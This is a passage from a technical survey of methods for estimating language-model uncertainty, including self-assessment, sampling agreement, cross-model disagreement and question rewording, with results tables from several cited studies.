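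On CoQA, averaging sometimes made calibration worse. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with the single-figure format, and its ECE was only 0.010. With five samples, the ECE rose to 0.108, even though AUROC improved from 0.682 to 0.727. Wang and Zhang attribute the higher ECE to a few inconsistent samples, which pulled down scores that were already close to the accuracy.

Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for every answer and is right 95% of the time. If one sample in five disagrees on half of the questions, the discount for disagreement lowers the score for those questions to 0.76. The average score is then 0.855, almost ten points below the accuracy. On HotpotQA, the same discount brought scores that were far too high closer to the actual accuracy. The average ECE is therefore lower partly because the tested models were mostly overconfident.

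GPT-5-mini's AUROC on CoQA also fell with the distribution format, from 0.803 to 0.727. The model got only about 28 of the 500 questions wrong, so chance could explain much of that drop. Taking more samples doesn't reliably help either. In tests with Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of written-confidence methods fluctuated as the number of samples grew, while methods that compare samples generally improved.

The multiple-choice results were similar. On TruthfulQA with five samples, the TopK and distribution formats had almost the same AUROC, 0.848 and 0.844, but the distribution format had a much lower ECE, 0.060 against 0.106. T3, which has the model argue for each option in turn and then assess the options given all the arguments, reached an AUROC of 0.858. But it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 81.4% with the single-figure format to 66.0%. Wang and Zhang suspect that seeing arguments for every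 option interfered with choosing the right one.

### Choosing among groups of sampled answers

A written distribution contains only the alternatives that the model produces in one reply. The clustered self-assessment method of Cao and colleagues collects alternatives by sampling, and then has the model choose between them:

1. Generate the answer to be scored by greedy decoding, and sample a few more answers at temperature 0.5.
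2. Group the answers, starting with the greedy one. An NLI model compares each new answer, in both directions, with the first member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group with which it is compatible, which roughly means that neither text contradicts the other. If there is no such group, it starts a new one.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each group and a final option, "None of the above". The prompt ends just after an opening bracket, so that the next token should be the letter of an option.
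4. Use the probability of the letter for the greedy answer's group as the confidence score.

If the greedy answer to the Normandy question is France, the options are (A) France, (B) Denmark, (C) Norway and (D) None of the above. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9, France scores 0.9. Three samples gave France, but it is listed only once, so the counts do not affect the score. The method uses the samples only to find rival answers, which may be why it needs so few.

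These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | Extra samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0 | 0.883 | 0.763 |
| P(True) | 0 | 0.890 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 2 | 0.757 | 0.735 |
| Semantic entropy | 16 | 0.871 | 0.812 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 2 | 0.933 | 0.840 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 8 | 0.940 | 0.850 |
| Clustered self-assessment | 16 | 0.941 | 0.851 |

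Clustered self-assessment with two extra samples did better than semantic entropy with sixteen. With eight, it had a higher AUROC than all thirteen baselines for each of the seven models, reaching 0.924 to 0.940 on TriviaQA and 0.821 to 0.853 on Natural Questions. It was also the best at ranking one-sentence summaries, though its AUROC was lower there, at 0.713 to 0.806. Its scores were also more useful as probabilities, with Brier scores of 0.072 to 0.118 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.117 to 0.215 for P(True).

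The grouping step is essential because without it, every sample becomes a separate option, and equivalent answers divide the probability between them. For example, if three options are all France, a probability of 0.9 split evenly between them gives each 0.3. When Cao and colleagues removed the grouping, Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.850 to 0.741, below that of P(True). The order of the options matters much less. The greedy answer is normally option A, and reversing or shuffling the options changed the AUROC by at most 0.024.

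Cao and colleagues left two important methods out of their comparison. Their P(True) baseline did not show the model its other samples, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that doing so helps. They also did not test a written distribution, which likewise puts candidate answers side by side. Their results are good evidence for giving the model rival answers to compare, but it is unclear how much the multiple-choice format adds. Their method also needs token probabilities.

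### Why self-reports run high

If Qwen3-4B was overconfident in every bin on HotpotQA, its ECE implies that it stated about 91% confidence on average but was right about a quarter of the time. Researchers have proposed several causes of overconfidence, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In training on human preferences, people rate or compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. If people favour confident replies, this training rewards confidence in wrong answers too. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that token probabilities are well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and other studies suggesting that they are badly calibrated after preference training. But that evidence concerns token probabilities, and in their own experiments the confidence figures that models wrote in their replies were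 better calibrated.

Preference training also can't fully explain poor self-assessment. Cao and colleagues used versions of Gemma 3 that had only been pretrained, and these had the worst Brier scores for P(True) of the seven models on both question-answering datasets.

Another proposed cause is a learned style of talking, which Wang and Zhang warn about. They note that written scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the style of the instructions. In their tests, GPT-5-mini became systematically underconfident under SteerConf, which uses prompts that call for different levels of caution. They attribute this to the most cautious prompt. An instruction about tone adds no information about the answer, so a score that changes with it must partly reflect style.

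A model that assesses its own answer may also repeat the mistake that produced it. The associations that made "The Gangster" seem like Walter Matthau's first film can make it seem right again when the model checks the answer. On this account, the assessment fails because nothing prompts the model to consider other answers.

Experiments by Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, support that explanation. DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence, while semantic entropy, computed from many samples, remained reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even for simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning. A separate model that read only this reasoning gave very similar confidence figures. Podolak and Verma conclude that the stated confidence may just summarize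 the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

Reasoning alone is not enough, since the models in Wang and Zhang's benchmark also reasoned before answering and several were still badly overconfident. The reasoning probably needs to consider other answers. That would also explain the good results of written distributions and clustered self-assessment, which both present the model with other answers.

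### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

If a model has private information about its own reliability, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness and the other's, either from the question and answer together or from the question alone.

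| Judge | Model judged | AUROC, answer shown | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |

When the judges could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen could more often recognize a wrong answer.

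Hiding the answer removes most of that benefit. The average AUROC was then 0.755 for models judging themselves and 0.743 for models judging each other, so any private information added very little. The paper's accuracy figures are less informative. The judges predicted Llama's correctness from the question alone with 78.2% and 77.6% accuracy, but always predicting that Llama was right would have done about as well.

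Fine-tuning could have hidden or overwritten some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning them. Each judged the answers of all five. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged their own answers and 0.694 when they judged another model's. Every model appears equally often as judge and as target in both averages, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own.

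These results are a strong reason to use the most capable judge available, whether or not it wrote the answer. A model's internal states could still hold private information that neither prompting nor this fine-tuning extracts. The results also mostly concern ranking, so a model could still be more overconfident about its own answers than about another model's.

### Training a better assessor

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, before proposing any answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The models predicted it well on familiar kinds of task and partly generalized to new ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

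Xiao and colleagues trained a generalized correctness model by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on questions and responses from eight models instead of one. Each response was labelled as right or wrong and with the name of the model that gave it. The score is the probability of "yes" when the trained model is asked whether a response is correct. For Llama3-70B's answers on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.849 and the ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True). A trained assessor should do better than P(True), which uses no labelled examples, but this one had only about a ninth as many parameters as Llama.

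A fairer comparison is with a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. That model predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835, while the one trained on all eight records reached 0.867. The second model was trained on about eight times as many examples, so extra data may help even when it comes from other models. It also reached an AUROC of 0.876 on answers from Phi-3-mini, which was absent from its training data. An assessor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini reached 0.853.

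The assessor was more accurate when given the chosen option as well as the question, and more accurate still when given the full response, so the phrasing of an answer carries information about whether it is right. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but barely changed the AUROC.

Past results can also help without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues retrieved five similar questions from Gemma3-27B's record, along with Gemma's responses and their labels, and put them in the prompt before asking Qwen3-32B for a written confidence. The AUROC for Gemma's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796, and the ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The method did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B. It is also slow, taking about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the fine-tuned assessor.

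Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier, without match labels, to predict the model's clustered self-assessment score from its internal states. Scoring a new answer therefore needs no extra samples. The training questions came from TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5-32B had better Brier scores than one trained on match labels.

Moving an assessor to a new dataset hurts its calibration more than its ranking. When Xiao and colleagues applied their MMLU-trained assessor to TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of an assessor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Adjusting the scores with labels for 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896.

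## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Output agreement requires only more answers to the same question, so the model doesn't have to judge its own answer as it does in self-evaluation. The score depends on the number of answers sampled, the sampling temperature, and the methods used to compare the answers and summarize the comparisons.

### Drawing the samples

An answer's share of the samples estimates the probability that the model gives that answer at the chosen temperature. If this probability is 0.6 for "France", five samples contain three "France" answers on average, but 32% of the time they contain two or fewer. The standard error of the share is 0.22 with five samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.07 with 50.

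Wang and Zhang sampled five answers per question, Lin and colleagues sampled 20, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 50. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. For LLaMA-13B on TriviaQA, Lin and colleagues found that three samples were enough to select answers much better than random rejection. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, also on TriviaQA. Going from five samples to 20 raised the AUROC of disagreement by only 0.01 to 0.06.

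The number of samples can also vary by question. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.

Researchers have not settled on a temperature either. Wang, Zhang and Ding sampled at 1.0. Hamidieh and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Lowering the temperature and limiting the tokens both tend to raise agreement, even though the model itself is unchanged. Researchers therefore need to retest a rule such as "accept the answer if at least 80% of the samples agree" whenever the temperature changes.

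### Comparing two answers

The comparison that takes the least compute counts shared words. Mean lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L score over all pairs of samples. "It is in France" scores 0.75 against "It is in Denmark" but only 0.40 against "France", so a difference in phrasing can lower the score more than a difference in meaning.

Embeddings have a similar weakness. Hoche and colleagues found that a general-purpose embedding rated sentences as very similar even when the key fact differed. An NLI model should do better on such pairs because its training data label contradictions separately from entailments. For example, "Normandy is in France" and "Normandy is in Denmark" are close in topic but contradict each other.

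This advantage doesn't appear in every test. When Hamidieh and colleagues compared samples from a single model on TriviaQA, the average AUROC over five models was 0.774 with embeddings and 0.769 with entailment probabilities. When they compared answers from different models, entailment did better, at 0.857 against 0.817. Different models may phrase the same answer differently, which would make a measure that is sensitive to phrasing less useful.

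An NLI model can also be used to check for either entailment or an absence of contradiction. Lin and colleagues got better results with entailment, and one of their examples suggests why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of these answers contradict each other, but they don't entail each other either, so the uncertainty score was low when based on contradiction and high when based on entailment.

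Some measures need a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing. Wang and Zhang use the common rule that each answer must entail the other. Lin and colleagues require only that entailment be more likely than contradiction in both directions, which groups more answers together. Grouping also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which an NLI model does not guarantee. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", Lin and colleagues point out that "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different.

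### Turning the comparisons into a score

The table shows six measures for the Normandy samples, assuming that each sample is just a country name and that similarity is 1 between identical names and 0 between different ones.

| Measure | Score for the question | Score for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meaning groups | 3 | None |
| Mean lexical similarity | 0.30 | None |
| Semantic entropy | 0.95 | None |
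| Sum of eigenvalues | 3.00 | None |
| Degree | 0.56 | France 0.60, Denmark 0.20 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | France −0.37, Denmark −0.89 |

Higher question scores mean more uncertainty, except for lexical similarity, where three of the ten pairs match. Higher answer scores mean more confidence.

The number of meaning groups ignores how many samples each group contains. Twenty samples split 19 to 1 between France and Denmark form two groups, and so do 20 samples split evenly. Semantic entropy does distinguish these cases. If group k contains a share pₖ of the samples, then

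semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and the 19-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.20. For Normandy, the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.31 + 0.64 = 0.95. Five samples can give anything from 0, when all agree, to ln 5 = 1.61, when all differ. The original version of semantic entropy weights the groups by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers' tokens. Wang and Zhang use the version above, which needs only the answers' text.

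The other three measures, from Lin and colleagues, use graded similarities instead of the yes-or-no decision. The m sampled answers are points in a network, and each pair i and j is connected with a weight wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, the average of their similarities in the two directions. The degree dᵢ of answer i is the sum of its weights, including its similarity of 1 to itself.

Dividing the degree by m gives a confidence score for the answer. Each France sample matches three of the five samples, so France scores 3/5 = 0.6, while Denmark matches only itself and scores 0.2. With yes-or-no similarities, this score is the answer's share of the samples, but near matches also raise it when similarities are graded. The question's uncertainty is the average over all samples of 1 minus the confidence, or (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8)/5 = 0.56.

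The sum of eigenvalues is a graded version of the number of meaning groups. Let W be the matrix of weights, D the diagonal matrix of degrees and I the identity matrix. The normalized graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

If λ₁ to λₘ are its eigenvalues, the uncertainty is the sum of max(0, 1 − λₖ). When the samples fall into separate groups of identical answers, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all the others are 1. The Normandy eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the sum is 3. For two answers with similarity w, the sum is 2/(1 + w). This is 2 if the answers have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and 1.33 if w is 0.5, as it might be for "Olympia" and "Greece".

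Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which places similar answers near each other. An answer's confidence is the negative of its distance from the average position. With three eigenvectors, the three France samples share a position 0.37 from the average, and Denmark is 0.89 away. The question's uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.41 here. These figures are not calibrated probabilities.

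Lin and colleagues used 20 samples per question to test how well such scores pick out questions that a model answers accurately. These are the AUARCs for LLaMA-13B:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 61.2 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Number of meaning groups | 78.8 | 67.6 | 28.2 |
| Mean lexical similarity | 80.3 | 78.2 | 40.2 |
| Semantic entropy, with token probabilities | 79.2 | 78.8 | 36.0 |
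| Sum of eigenvalues | 85.0 | 81.3 | 40.4 |
| Perfect rejection | 87.0 | 86.3 | 47.7 |

The sum of eigenvalues beat the number of groups and lexical similarity in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It beat semantic entropy in seven of the nine combinations where token probabilities were available. Lexical similarity did surprisingly well, perhaps because short answers can be worded in only a few ways. The number of groups did worst. Its AUARC for GPT-3.5's answers on CoQA was 80.7, barely above the 79.8 from rejecting answers at random.

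The exact formula matters less once a score uses graded similarities. Degree, eccentricity and the sum of eigenvalues performed similarly, and Lin and colleagues found that the choice among them mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. More elaborate formulas have made little difference. Kernel language entropy, for example, counts a neutral pair as half a match and computes an entropy from the whole network. Wang and Zhang's benchmark includes it among eleven sampling-based methods, two of which also reword the question. The methods' average AUROCs on open-ended questions differed by less than 0.03.

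### Long answers

Two long answers almost never match in full. They may explain the same result differently, or agree on most facts and conflict on one. A program can either compare just the final answers or split each text into smaller pieces and score each one.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared final answers in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a study of 685,000 responses from twelve models to science and mathematics questions. They took 250 questions from each dataset and sampled ten responses to each prompt. The average response ranged from 286 tokens on a set of simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

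For calculation problems, a second prompt extracted the final number, and the confidence score was the share of the ten responses that reached the same number. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option right or wrong in a separate prompt. If it judged an option wrong in nine of ten responses, that judgement scored 0.9. The paper also gives a formula that excludes the response being scored, which would make this score 8/9, but its reported scores fit the simpler share.

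Of the four signals tested, only agreement was well calibrated across models and datasets. Written confidence clustered at a few high values. P(True) was often close to 1, because many of the models put nearly all of their token probability on one label whether or not it was right. Claim-conditioned probability multiplies together a confidence for each token, so its score falls towards zero as a response gets longer, whether or not the response is correct. The study did not test semantic entropy or the graph measures, partly because most such scores do not lie between 0 and 1.

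These results hold for one fixed temperature. Müller and colleagues argue that varying it would have added little. But sampled answers agree almost completely at temperatures close to 0, so the calibration of agreement must depend on temperature to some extent.

A final answer can also be right when the text around it contains errors, and a biography or summary has no final answer. For such texts, researchers score the parts separately. For each sentence of the answer, SelfCheckGPT uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that each of the other samples contradicts it, and averages these probabilities to get the sentence's uncertainty. LUQ measures how strongly the other samples entail the sentence, and a variant of LUQ first splits sentences into single facts.

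Another method that Wang and Zhang describe extracts claims from all the samples and builds a network that links each claim to the samples that support it. Suppose three samples about Normandy all say that it is in France. The first two add that William the Conqueror was its duke, and the third adds that it borders Denmark. A claim's score is the number of other claims and samples in the network divided by the total number of steps needed to reach them all from that claim. The France claim scores 5/7 = 0.71, the William claim 5/11 = 0.45, and the Denmark claim 5/13 = 0.38. Counting the supporting samples would rank these claims in the same order, but the two methods can differ in larger networks, because a claim's score also rises when it appears in samples that share many other claims.

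Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one takes a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues left claim-level methods out of their study because, in trials, their prompts for extracting claims often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims per scientific answer, each requiring a separate model call to check. Claims in a chain of reasoning also depend on one another, so an early mistake can make several later claims wrong.

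### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently, as the question about Walter Matthau's first film showed. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples all give that answer in 77% of cases, and drawing more samples only makes the estimate of the 95% more precise. Such an error could come from a false statement in the training data, a common misconception or a tendency to choose certain options.

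Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had sampled for an assignment. The participants used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two sets of hard questions: the most carefully checked part of GPQA, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The confidence score was the share of samples that gave the majority answer, and the label recorded whether that answer was right.

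The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and dataset, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. These figures understate how well agreement separates correct from incorrect answers, because a correlation with a yes-or-no label cannot reach 1. Ignoring ties, the correlation equals (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. The lowest value, for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Agreement probably works better on AIME because independent mistakes rarely lead to the same number, whereas each GPQA question has only three wrong options.

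| Model on GPQA | Average agreement | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but they were no more accurate than the mini version's. They were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% when agreement was at least 80%, so requiring high agreement barely reduced the error rate. The same errors also recurred for different people with different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave confident but wrong answers to everyone who tried them.

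These results seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who found agreement well calibrated on GPQA too. Reasoning may explain part of the difference. Their models wrote long solutions, and in Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28% on the same questions. The two studies also scored different things. Müller and colleagues scored a right-or-wrong judgement on each option, and three of every four options are wrong. A model that rejected every option would show complete agreement across samples and be right in 75% of its judgements without answering any question. Good calibration on such judgements therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration for the option a system finally chooses.

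Some of the agreement on GPQA had little to do with the content of the options. Ding took 48 questions, put the options in two new random orders and sampled 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although D was the correct answer to a quarter of the questions in the original order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but with so few questions the margins of error overlap. A system for multiple-choice questions could shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for a letter would show up as disagreement.

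Ding also compared agreement with self-evaluation on 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for written confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The 95% interval for agreement runs from 0.05 to 0.57, which is too wide to rank the three signals. Written confidence had the best risk-coverage curve, but only 39 of the 50 questions had a usable confidence figure, and those may have been easier to rank.

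The audit is also limited because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with one prompt and known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right 48% of the time. The differences in correlation and calibration were too small to be reliable at that sample size. A minority of the GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have wrong reference answers, which would exaggerate the number of confident errors.

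GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason before answering, so the 48% figure may not apply to current models. A smaller test suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Ding sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that was slightly more accurate on these questions, had an error rate of 20% among its high-agreement answers.

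### Adding answers from other models

If one model repeats a mistake, another model may give a different answer. Hamidieh and colleagues use this to supplement agreement within a model. They start with two quantities:

- **Disagreement within the model** is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its own answers. With yes-or-no similarities, this is the question-level degree score, 0.56 for Normandy.
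- **Disagreement across models** is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of a set of comparison models.

The method subtracts the disagreement within the model from the disagreement across models to get epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this is the right model for the question. The final score adds this difference back to the disagreement within the model, so it equals the disagreement across models.

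Suppose a model always answers "The Gangster" for Matthau's first film, and a comparison model always answers "The Kentuckian". Disagreement within the first model is 0, but disagreement across the two is 1, so the new score exposes the error. For Normandy, if the comparison model always answers France, disagreement across the models is 0.4, lower than the 0.56 within the first model. The difference of −0.16 is a strange value for an uncertainty, but the lower total makes sense because the comparison model gives the first model's majority answer.

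The main experiments used five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks with 100 prompts each. To keep the number of answers equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC rose on every task. Excluding a translation task for which the paper gives conflicting figures, the gain was largest on HotpotQA (from 0.582 to 0.733) and smallest on TruthfulQA (from 0.533 to 0.557). For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

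The method helps most with errors that agreement within a model fails to detect. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within the model, wrong answers had a clearly larger difference between the two quantities than right ones. In a further test on TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave a higher average AUROC (0.886) than 20 answers from a single model (0.772). The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives only 0.817 on the same dataset with ten answers from five models.

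Many of the individual results are based on few wrong answers. On CoQA, where the average AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.800, each model got only three to seven of the 100 questions wrong. The score also got worse for eight of the 45 model-task pairs outside translation, five of them involving Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models can count against a strong model's right answers. On TriviaQA, however, the same small models improved the scores of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.

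The method suits questions with one right answer that models tend to phrase alike. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. Running several models also takes more processor time, even when the number of answers stays the same. On one graphics processor, loading five models in turn and sampling two answers from each took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. With a processor for each model, the time fell to about 78 seconds.

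The most serious objection is that models make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping data. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between models will then understate the uncertainty. Ding measured these shared errors on 46 GPQA questions by counting how often GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The expected shares of matching answers account for each model's preference for certain letters.

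| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is unlikely to be due to chance for Haiku and Sonnet, but it could be for Opus. In most of these cases, comparing the two models would have made a wrong answer look more reliable. The overlap should be smaller on open-ended questions, where models can be wrong in more ways. This may be why Hamidieh and colleagues found clear gains there. Some of the shared errors may also be due to incorrect reference answers. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, and on one of those they all chose D when the reference answer was B.

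## Measuring how the answer changes when the question is reworded

Comparing several models can expose an error that one model repeats in every sample, but it requires running the other models too. Rewording the question can sometimes expose such an error with a single model. *SPUQ* gives an example from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts: "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is Yes, but GPT-3 answered No with a probability of 92%. At that probability, five samples would all be No about two-thirds of the time. When given four paraphrases, GPT-3 answered Yes (83%), No (97%), Yes (94%) and No (95%), so its answer changed with the wording even though its probability was always high.

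### Why a new wording carries information

*Inv-Entropy* justifies rewording with a simplified model. Suppose the truth is a smooth function f of a vector x, and the model is an approximation g. We don't know f, but we know some directions in which x can move without changing f, just as we know that a paraphrase should not change the right answer. If x moves by small random steps in those directions, with standard deviation σ, then

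variance of g ≈ σ² × |∇g|² × sin²θ,

where ∇g is the gradient of g and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and g. For example, let f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 0.5x₂. Steps along x₂ leave f unchanged, but they give g a variance of 0.25σ², which reveals that g depends on something irrelevant.

Rewording can't detect an error that stays the same across wordings. In the same model, if g = x₁ + 3, the variance is zero although g is wrong everywhere. A language model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording also looks perfectly stable, and GPT-4.1 did this on many questions in Ding's audit.

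Rewording produces a signal even at temperature 0, where repeated samples are identical. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain why for two possible answers, A and B. Let d be A's logit minus B's, averaged over rewordings. Each rewording adds random noise to d, and greedy decoding picks A whenever the result is positive. If the noise follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of rewordings that give A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is the model's probability for A at temperature 1. With d = 0.85, the model at temperature 0 always answers A to a typical wording, but 30% of rewordings produce B.

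On this account, rewording only recovers a probability that ordinary sampling would also reveal, but it can add information if the noise is wider. With noise s times as wide, the share of A equals its probability at temperature s, so the answers can vary even when the model gives nearly all its probability to one of them. In the Jay-Z example, three of the five wordings produced No, whereas GPT-3 gave No a probability of 92% under the original wording.

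### Kinds of alteration

Some alterations change the question itself, and others change the passage or instructions around it.

| Alteration | How it works | What a changed answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A language model rewrites the question | Dependence on phrasing |
| Back-translation | Software translates the text into French and back | Dependence on phrasing |
| Reordering | Sentences in the context change places | Dependence on where a fact appears |
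| Repetition | A context sentence that contains a name appears several times | Dependence on how often a name appears |
| Stopword removal | Common words such as "the" and "to" disappear | Dependence on words with little content |
| Dummy tokens | The prompt gains blank lines or extra question marks | Dependence on formatting |
| System message | "You are a helpful assistant" becomes "You are a friendly assistant" | Dependence on the assigned role |
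| Clarification | The prompt gains a detail that settles what the question means | More than one reading of the question |

*Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates four of these with the Normandy question. The prompt comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its passage calls Normandy a region of France but also says that the Normans descended from raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway. In the illustration, the answer is Iceland after back-translation, Denmark after reordering, France after repetition and Norway after stopword removal. The paper later uses such changes as inputs to a regression that predicts whether an answer is right.

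They chose back-translation because, in early trials, a language model asked to paraphrase a long context left parts of it out. Their stopword filter keeps negative words, since removing "not" would reverse a sentence's meaning. Removing other stopwords can also lose meaning. Without "from" and "to", for example, "flights from London to Paris" and "flights to London from Paris" both become "flights London Paris".

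### Checking that the meaning survives

A changed answer is evidence against the model only if rewording the question left the correct answer the same. Pedapati and colleagues checked this on SQuAD by using an NLI model to test whether the original prompt entailed each reworded version. It entailed 99.81% of the back-translated versions, 99.66% of those with repeated sentences, 99.23% of the reordered ones and 99.12% of those without stopwords.

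These figures are reassuring about added or altered facts, but the check can't detect missing facts because it only tests whether the original passage entails the altered one. If an alteration deleted the statement that Normandy is in France, the original would still entail the remaining text, which might no longer answer the question. The paper's back-translated example drops a clause about the Normans' descendants merging with the cultures of West France. That loss doesn't affect this question, but it could affect another. Testing whether the altered text also entails the original would catch such omissions.

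Labelled questions allow a different check, because accuracy should barely change if the rewordings preserve meaning. Yang and colleagues had three small models reword multiple-choice science questions and answer ten rewordings of each, then took the most common answer. On a hard set called ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 61.9% when it replaced words with synonyms and to 52.5% when it paraphrased more freely. Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell less, from 50.8% to between 44% and 45%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings completely destroyed the meaning.

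One of their examples shows how this can happen without an obvious mistake. The question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. An expanded version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion". This is true, since saliva contains enzymes, but two of the wrong options also mention enzymes.

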